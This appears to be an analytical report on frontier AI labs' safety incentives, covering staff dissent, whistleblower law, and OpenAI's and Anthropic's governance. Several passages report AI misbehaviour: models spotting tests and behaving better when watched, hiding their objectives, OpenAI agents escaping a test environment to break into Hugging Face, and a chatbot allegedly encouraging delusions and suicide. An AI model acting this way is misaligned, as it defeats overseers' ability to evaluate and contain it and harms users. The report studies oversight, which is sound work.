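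By November, doubts had spread well beyond the people willing to resign. Axios reported that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Its report drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with the labs' internal discussions, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Some thought people could keep control of much more capable models, while others wanted to pause training. A particular worry was that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere. The interviews are evidence that some staff at both labs hold these views, but not of how many do.

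### Opinions are safer to share than information

Expressing alarm in public seems to have become less risky for lab staff since 2024. That year, OpenAI staff anonymously signed a letter that mainly asked for permission to speak. More recently, weeks before his employer's expected stock market listing, Hubinger said publicly that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and he kept his job. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models were getting better at working out when people were watching them.

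One reason may be that the labs' leaders now say similar things. Dario Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down after Hubinger's post, so Hubinger took some risk, but his view was not new to Anthropic. Firing a well-known safety researcher for being afraid of AI would also have caused a scandal. A junior engineer unknown to journalists may not have this protection. A lab could also punish her without firing her, for instance by giving her less interesting work or less computing power.

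Sharing confidential details is still dangerous for employees. Hubinger and Marks described their own beliefs and the general state of research, but neither published a test result or described an unreleased model. This makes public dissent less useful than it looks, because a legislator who hears that researchers are frightened can't tell whether they have seen something alarming or are simply pessimistic. Staff must often keep secret the information the legislator would need to find out.

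Some companies remain much less tolerant of criticism. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir, Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. Transformer reports that on a London stage, she theatrically sealed her lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook.

### Do staff trust internal channels?

An employee who trusts her company's own procedure for reporting concerns has less need to go public. There is little good survey evidence on whether lab staff trust theirs. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns to protect AI workers who report concerns, has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI. It asks about barriers to speaking up, how concerns are handled and where people can take them, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Respondents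 don't have to name their employer, which may reassure the people with most to fear, but the results will probably not show which labs' staff trust their procedures.

A commercial survey suggests that silence is common in the wider industry. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The 82% includes people whose concern was about capability or accuracy rather than safety, such as an exaggerated sales claim, and anyone who had kept quiet even once. The two reasons are more informative than the 82%, because an employer's internal procedure can't easily remove either risk.

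AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* compared what seven frontier labs disclose about their procedures for raising concerns, and found wide variation in which concerns they cover, how they protect staff from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are. OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, according to Transformer. The same lawyers would have to defend the company if a concern turned into a lawsuit, so an employee might reasonably wonder whose interests they will put first. One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch would not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign asking labs to publish details of their procedures.

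In most of the whistleblowing cases that AIWI has collected from AI and other technology companies, the person first raised the concern internally, and usually reported it outside the company when that failed. This is some evidence that whistleblowers don't rush to the press. The cases provide little evidence about how often internal reports succeed, because a concern that a company deals with promptly rarely becomes a whistleblowing case.

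### Should people who care about safety leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published a letter to researchers at the labs, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue research he loved, and suspects that others are doing the same. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time, and he wants safety-minded researchers to work for organisations without shareholders.

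Bengio was inviting people to leave their jobs while recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was open about recruiting, and it helps his argument in one respect, since researchers who leave need somewhere useful to go.

Bengio grants that staff have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. Hirschman described another reason. He noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed bad even though customers could switch to trucks, and thought this was partly because the customers who would have complained most loudly were among the first to switch. If the researchers most worried about safety resign, a lab may likewise lose the people most likely to object to its next dangerous decision.

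Hirschman also saw that some people can leave an organisation without escaping what it does. A railway customer who switches to trucks no longer suffers from late trains, but a researcher who resigns from a lab is still affected by its models. She may therefore stay because she thinks things would be worse without her. Hirschman warned that this reasoning can keep people in an organisation too long. Officials who opposed the Vietnam War stayed in the US government hoping to moderate its policy, and their colleagues grew used to their objections and discounted them.

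The dispute over whether objectors should stay or resign depends largely on whether they have enough influence to change decisions. For example, ten safety researchers at a lab might oppose a dangerous launch. If managers would back down only when at least eight people object, three resignations could let the launch go ahead. If it would take twenty objectors, all ten could resign without affecting the decision, and they might do more good by explaining publicly why they left.

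Events since 2024 support both sides. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns during tests that nobody outside the company could have run at that stage. But Robinson stayed for three and a half years and concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside. He wrote that perhaps he should have remained and fought for deeper changes, but that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider them.

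Leaving has also made it easier for others to speak, including people who stayed. Kokotajlo's refusal helped free many former colleagues from their agreements, and Coxon's resignation prompted Hubinger and Marks to make their views public. However, Coxon's post might have had much less effect if nobody at Anthropic had been willing to confirm what he said.

The effect of leaving may depend on a person's job. Coxon trained more capable models, so when he left, Anthropic lost some of the work he objected to, at least until it replaced him. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab becomes less able to find dangers, and it may not slow down to compensate. Some leave to scrutinize labs from outside. Benton left Anthropic to join METR because he doubted that governments would restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what they were doing. METR can see more than most outsiders, but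 only if labs cooperate, and the dispute over Korbak suggests that cooperation could easily suffer.

Better evidence would come from records of how many safety objections staff at the labs made before each launch, who made them, how senior they were and what managers changed as a result. If similar objections succeeded less often after prominent researchers left, that would support staying. If they rarely succeeded even when those researchers were there, that would support Bengio's advice. Koch has asked companies to publish statistics on the use and results of their internal whistleblowing channels. Those statistics would help, but they would leave out most objections, which never become formal reports.

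Researchers could also study who replaces the people who leave. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and only about 16 remained by August 2024. He told Goldman that people were "individually giving up", and that he regretted not leaving sooner. Some who stayed moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Researchers could ask whether the people OpenAI hired afterwards were as willing to object as those who had left, and whether managers listened to them any more than to their predecessors.

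## Do companies founded to make AI safe escape these incentives?

Researchers who lose faith in one lab's commitment to safety often start or join another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike moved there within weeks of leaving OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it could choose its research without needing to earn a return for investors.

The case for a safety-minded lab starts from the belief that somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever any one company does. A careful company that also builds it can study the strongest models, show other companies that safeguards are practical, and speak to governments with some authority. Training such models costs billions of dollars, so the company must sell a lot of AI. Its founders hope that a reputation for care will help by attracting researchers who worry about safety and customers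 who want reliable products.

On this theory, income is a means to the mission, but a manager can defend almost any commercial decision that way. She could argue, for example, that launching three weeks early wins customers, whose money pays for the next model, which keeps the lab influential. The theory doesn't specify how much safety is worth giving up for a given amount of influence.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

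Both companies are now public benefit corporations (PBCs). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, explains that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

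In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated the difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation (PBC) with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run it. A PBC's directors could have considered more than the price.

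The status therefore protects directors who put the mission first, but does much less to compel those who don't. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance the three interests, and they often gain when directors neglect the mission. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. People harmed by a model may have other grounds to sue, but they can't enforce this duty.

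A PBC must also report regularly on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts rather than their results. There is no agreed measure of long-term benefit to humanity, so directors can largely decide for themselves whether they are providing it.

Still, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of the status, especially after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

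### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Even so, the episode suggests that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if staff and investors side with him.

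OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect most of its board. When it introduced the trust, Anthropic wrote that it expected trustees to deal with extreme events rather than intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They could, for instance, give executives good reason to test new models for catastrophic risks instead of caring only about being first to market.

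| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' special share normally decides the other three |
| Financial stake of the mission's guardian | 26% of the company | None |
| Who normally decides whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
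| Who outside management can stop a release | The foundation's safety committee, explicitly | The board oversees management, but its power over a particular release is less explicit |

OpenAI's committee has clearer power than Anthropic's board to say no to a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board over such a model.

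Anthropic's trustees have less to lose from a delay, though. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a delay that cut its value by 1% would cost the foundation $2.6 billion it could have spent on charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, according to the nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

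Some critics worry more that directors meant to protect a company's mission will use their power badly than that they will have too little of it. Fortune (2026) interviewed Fried, whose paper argues that OpenAI's directors hurt both investors and the mission in 2023. Altman, whom the directors had fired, returned, while the directors and several leading researchers who cared most about safety left. Fried thinks the foundation's directors are hardly more constrained today.

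The trust's majority on Anthropic's board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, works out who held each seat in early October. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three trust directors and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who could normally break a tie, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust's directors therefore could not outvote the rest for about five months, although the trust could have changed this by filling the seat.

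### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the five classes of stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The trust holds one Class T share, which elects its directors. The public can buy Class A shares, but Anthropic told them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters".

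This shields the founders from shareholders who want faster profits, but it doesn't determine how they use that freedom. Mark Zuckerberg has long had similar control of Meta, which still faced disputes over its research on young users. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Each owns about 240 million shares. At $100 a share, which would value the company at roughly $1.7 trillion, the 20% each keeps would be worth $4.8 billion. A founder who plans to give the rest to good causes also has an unselfish reason to want the share price to rise.

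Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The first claim is right about most shareholder votes while the Class F share exists, but that share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The claim is less clearly right about the board, where the trust's four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive. However, Sharma (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one seat has additional approval requirements, so the trust may not be able to fill all four as it likes.

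Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust depends on which matters the employees vote on, and the summary of share classes at the front of the filing doesn't list them. The summary describes no general power for founders and employees to remove the trust's directors or reverse the board's decisions. They could more plausibly have a power to change the trust itself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that, under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Founders and employees could therefore probably change the trust's rules in special circumstances, but not overrule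 it in an ordinary dispute about a launch.

Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave. The trust would still choose most of the board, but public shareholders would then decide the matters that the founders had controlled through their share.

He describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at resisting pressure, but they would probably need to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

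Outside shareholders can do little to make the trust work as promised. According to Sharma, they can enforce its agreement only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year. If the shares carrying those votes were worth $1 trillion in total, that stake would be worth $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can also enforce the agreement, but outside shareholders would be most likely to challenge the conduct of these same parties.

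### What Anthropic told investors about danger

The filing is useful evidence because Anthropic had to describe its mission to people who mainly wanted to know about profit. It warned them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company share this concern. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

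Nolan reports that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

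Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is Shavell's problem, in which a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes, and Anthropic's lawyers evidently take it seriously.

Mowshowitz describes the core business plan in the filing as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. So the plan for making money makes the company rely more on research by models whose alignment it may become less able to measure.

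Anthropic treated its safety positions as a financial risk too. According to Chakravorti, the company warned that customers might demand extra contractual protections because of the Pentagon dispute, and that its public statements about the dangers of AI might be "used against us in litigation". Staying silent would also be a legal risk, since shareholders can sue a company for hiding a danger from them.

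### Promises and costly choices

A lab's actions when safety is expensive are better evidence of its priorities than its statements to investors. Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that commitment in February. Under the current policy, according to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to go ahead. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve their case if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the dangers other companies' AI would pose anyway.

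That is still a real check. But Anthropic has replaced a rule with a judgement that executives will make when a delay is most expensive. Withdrawing a promise is arguably more honest than leaving it on a website and breaking it later, although the promise was valuable only because it was supposed to hold when the company had reasons to break it.

Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons also led to a confrontation with the government in February. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, in addition to the order for federal agencies to stop using its technology. In August a federal judge largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, according to Nolan.

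This refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic will lose business for a principle. Its executives may not have foreseen how harshly the government would respond, but they kept refusing after they knew. By then the dispute was so public that giving in would also have damaged the company's reputation, and concern for its image may have helped keep it firm. Because the refusal was about what customers may do with the technology, it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to stop building.

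On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

The delay probably costs Anthropic a significant amount, but the company can afford it. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or nearly $8 billion every six weeks. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost nearly $0.8 billion in revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

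The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which doesn't bind other labs. The estimate measures only time, however. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, its next model may be harder to steal or easier to control.

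The delay therefore did little to slow AI. On Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, yet five weeks later it announced that it had slowed down slightly on its own. Reputation may have been part of the reason, because the announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading and 12 days after a public attack on its safety record.

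### Does reputation reward care or the appearance of it?

Ethics washing improves a company's image but not its conduct. Companies benefit from it when customers and job applicants can't tell a careful lab from one that only sounds careful.

Suppose that a reputation for being careful brings a lab $200 million of extra business. A statement of principles costs any lab $1 million to produce, so careful and careless labs will both publish one, and readers can't use it to tell them apart. Letting independent testers examine everything might cost a careful lab $50 million and a careless one $500 million, because the careless lab would have many more faults to fix. Only the careful lab would agree to the testing, so agreeing would show that a lab is careful.

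By this standard the Pentagon refusal was more than ethics washing, since Anthropic gave up business that many companies would have accepted. The February change to its policy doesn't fit the accusation of ethics washing well either, because a lab that cared only about its image would have had good reason to keep an impressive promise until it had to break it. The accusation is more plausible for Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI, which help its reputation while its business plan depends on building such AI.

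It is hard to tell how customers responded to the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, so the dispute clearly didn't stop its growth. But growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes mostly to a period when its models were weak relative to rivals'. Total revenue can't show whether the refusal attracted more business than it drove away. A better test would compare sales to defence contractors with sales to similar companies that do no military work. A test of the effect on recruiting would compare the share of candidates who accepted Anthropic's job offers before and after February with the same share at other labs.

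Outsiders find it even harder to check safety itself. Stokel-Walker quotes Aprill's complaint that companies "are not required to make very much public" about how they govern themselves, which matches what happened with Anthropic's trust. The company announced the trust in 2023, but loops was still asking it to publish the agreement in October 2026. Until Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 that month, the public could not see how large a shareholder majority was needed to change the trust, so they could not properly judge how strong it was.

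Model tests are no easier to verify. Outsiders usually can't examine a lab's strongest internal model or see how many times the lab changed it before it passed. If Anthropic is right that models are getting better at hiding their objectives, its own staff may also be unable to tell whether its safety claims are true.

People can also make false claims without being dishonest. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" where people really think their work is good for humanity. Someone who believes this may see each commercial success as progress for safety, and her sincerity may make her very convincing.

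### The argument from less careful rivals

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to be the first to build the self-improving AI it warns against. The statement's organisers also cited the February change to the pause commitments. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed it, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Some signers were safety researchers, while others want AI to advance faster. They presumably agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings but disagree about what it should do instead.

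The accusation about self-improving AI is largely accurate, judging by Anthropic's filing. Whether the company is "safe" depends on what it is compared with. A company can be more careful than all its competitors and still run risks that nobody should run. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence suggests that it may be running such risks.

Anthropic's defenders reply that if it alone stopped building these systems, less careful companies would take its customers and staff and build them anyway. Kreps also worried about competition, and wondered whether American labs would loosen their existing safeguards when customers could switch to open Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

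Suppose a careful lab's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its only rival's has a 3% chance. The total risk is about 4%. If the careful lab stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. The defenders are right only if stopping would push the rival's risk above 4%, perhaps because no competitor would be left to show that better safeguards are possible. But competition from the careful lab may be one reason the rival hurries. If the rival's risk would fall to 2% without that pressure, stopping would halve the total.

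There is some evidence for both effects. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Altman and the heads of other labs supported him, and they might have ignored someone who didn't run a leading lab. On the other hand, OpenAI missed sales targets in 2026 while Anthropic was winning customers in coding and business, the kind of pressure that leads managers to rush a launch. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

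The defenders' argument is also a much weaker reason to avoid a short delay than to avoid giving up. Anthropic waited six weeks without letting rivals take over the field, and with $131 billion it could probably wait longer. How much longer depends on how quickly customers would leave and rivals would catch up, which the company can estimate better than its critics.

Every lab can make the same argument. If five labs each believe the other four will go ahead, each can conclude that its own model adds little danger. All five then continue, even if they would all rather stop together. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve such reasoning, which makes it harder to use carelessly, but the reasoning could still be correct. A lab that continues only because of its rivals should want a law that binds them all, as Amodei says he does. Its lobbying is therefore worth watching, particularly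 on proposed rules that would burden it as much as its competitors.

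## What could change the incentives?

In the simple model, a company that cares only about its own income repairs a fault when the repair costs less than the loss it expects from doing nothing. Reformers can therefore make caution more profitable by making harm more likely to come to light, increasing what the company loses when that happens, or lowering the cost of the repair. That cost includes any sales that rivals take during a delay, so a law that slows every lab equally can lower it.

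### Making harm more visible

The company in the hypothetical screening-tool example had only a 5% chance of being exposed. If whistleblowers, outside testers or mandatory reporting raised that chance to a little over 20%, fixing the tool would become cheaper than leaving it as it is, even if the penalty stayed the same.

California protects some AI company employees who report the most severe dangers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, but it forbids all of them to punish certain employees for reporting a "catastrophic risk" to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,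 or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing such dangers have this protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this group could be a small safety team or a large share of a lab's staff, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors and outside firms that evaluate models have no protection, although labs often hire contractors to test models. Read literally, the law also doesn't cover an employee who reports a danger they expect to kill 49 people.

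SB 53 may be most useful for what it lets employees report under California's older whistleblower law. The act requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and forbids them to make materially false statements about it. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee can report a breach under the older law, whatever her job. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has, for instance, skipped a test it promised to run, and doesn't have to predict how many people a model might kill.

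SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, about nine seconds of OpenAI's projected 2026 revenue. LawAI expects the employee's own lawsuit to deter companies more. It also doubts that her warning would achieve much, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger doesn't involve breaking the law.

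Congress has been considering broader protection. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote in support of it. In June 2026 two of its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Congress had passed neither version when they wrote in August. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

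The U.S. Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A worker who won her case would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill doesn't mention unvested shares, which can be worth far more to a lab researcher than her salary. They would presumably continue to vest if she got her job back.

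Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors as well as employees and, as LawAI points out, their family members. Protecting family members could matter because both members of a couple often work for AI companies.

### A danger that breaks no law

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate these differences with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Suppose that, weeks earlier, an OpenAI employee had realised that the test environment was too weak to contain the agents. Her managers disagreed, so she warned a government agency. A weak test environment is not in itself illegal, though the break-in that followed might be.

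| Law | Status | Who it covers | Would it protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Employees | Not unless she reasonably suspected a breach of the law |
| SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for catastrophic risks | Only if she reasonably believed the danger was on the scale the law requires |
| New York's whistleblower law | In force | Employees and contractors | Probably, if she worked in New York |
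| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | Probably |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Employees, contractors and others | Possibly, if she worked in the EU |

SB 53 covers incidents in which an agent escapes and hacks another company, but an employee reporting the risk would also need reason to expect mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. Few people could honestly have predicted that from a flaw in a test environment. She would have a much better case if OpenAI's published plan had promised stronger containment, because she could then report the broken promise without having to predict the damage.

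In Europe, the answer depends on whether the company broke its duty to assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, her report would not concern a breach.

All the American laws in the table protect reports to officials or to people inside the company. A researcher who gives the same information to a journalist or to METR, the nonprofit that audits labs, would need some other protection.

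### Incident reports and outside testers

Whistleblowers are less necessary if companies must report their own failures. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. But most of the incidents on the law's list involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face isn't known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under SB 53, though the company disclosed it anyway.

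The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but customers can't use the reports to choose a safer supplier. The reports are useful mainly if officials act on them, but LawAI finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change anything.

Outside testers can look for dangers before anyone is hurt. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use such testers, but doesn't require them to use any. One federal bill would go further and make developers of advanced AI report incidents and accept outside audits. It and ten other AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The audits' value would depend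 largely on who chose the auditors, since companies have reason to hire lenient ones. A regulator could assign them instead and pay them from a fee on all the labs.

### Making harm more costly

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation, or about 15 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for OpenAI would be about $1 billion. Because this maximum grows with the company, the fine is much harder to treat as an ordinary expense.

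Lawsuits may also change companies' incentives by costing them money. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms. The company replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

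The harms in these suits probably lose OpenAI little revenue, because people who are growing dependent on a chatbot are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions. In a private suit, a family usually has to show that ChatGPT contributed to one person's death or illness, which is hard when that person was already unwell. The states may need less proof about any individual, because they claim that OpenAI misrepresented its product. No court has yet decided whether the claims are true, but Meta's settlement with 47 states for about $17 billion gives OpenAI's managers some idea of what losing or settling could cost.

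AI companies could face more lawsuits if Congress changes the law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Democrats then won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But they will still be short of the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate, and President Trump can veto what they pass.

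Even liability rules that are generous to plaintiffs do little about the largest harms, because a court can't make a company pay more than it has. They work best for harms like those in the suits against OpenAI, which are serious but well within what the company could pay.

### How liability can discourage warnings

The heavier the liability, the more reason lawyers have to keep warnings out of emails, where plaintiffs could later find them.

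Public candour about AI's dangers carries a similar risk, because it gives people who sue the company more to quote. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop them developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

A legal duty to assess risk can counter the incentive to avoid studying it, because having no study can then lead to a fine or hurt the company in court. In the invented case, the company with the screening tool was at least $1.5 million better off if it never studied the fault, so the expected fine for skipping the study would have to be more than that. A $1 million fine would be too small even if the state caught every offender, but a $10 million fine would be enough if the state caught somewhat more than 15%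 of them. Plaintiffs could also ask in court why the company had no assessment.

SB 53 creates such a duty for catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the dangers of using models internally. The law doesn't require them to study whether a chatbot harms lonely people, which is closer to what the states allege against OpenAI.

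A company could still meet a legal requirement to assess risks by doing a shallow study. That is harder if the law specifies which questions the study must answer, or if an outsider can repeat the work. Legislators could also limit how plaintiffs use an assessment in court when the company acted promptly on its findings. This would protect companies that look for problems and fix them, but not those that ignore the dangers they find.

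### Making care cheaper inside the firm

Early review can make problems much easier to fix, because a team can change its data before training the model. But an employee of a large financial firm told Wang and colleagues that its responsible AI staff could not join every project at the start, because thousands of teams were working on models at any given time and 80% of the models never came into use.

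Suppose a firm starts 1,000 models and launches 200, and a review takes one day. Reviewing every model at the start takes 800 more days than reviewing only those that reach launch, or four days per launched model. Early review is worthwhile if it saves more than four days of repairs on the average launched model. It might, since a repair that requires new training data can take weeks. A short questionnaire could identify the riskiest projects and avoid most of the wasted reviews.

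For problems that appear late, a participant at a social media company used "time-boxes", in which a team agreed to delay its launch by a fixed number of weeks to work on the problem. Teams found this easier to accept because they knew when the delay would end. But teams only had to show that they had tried, and users still suffer if the problem isn't fixed.

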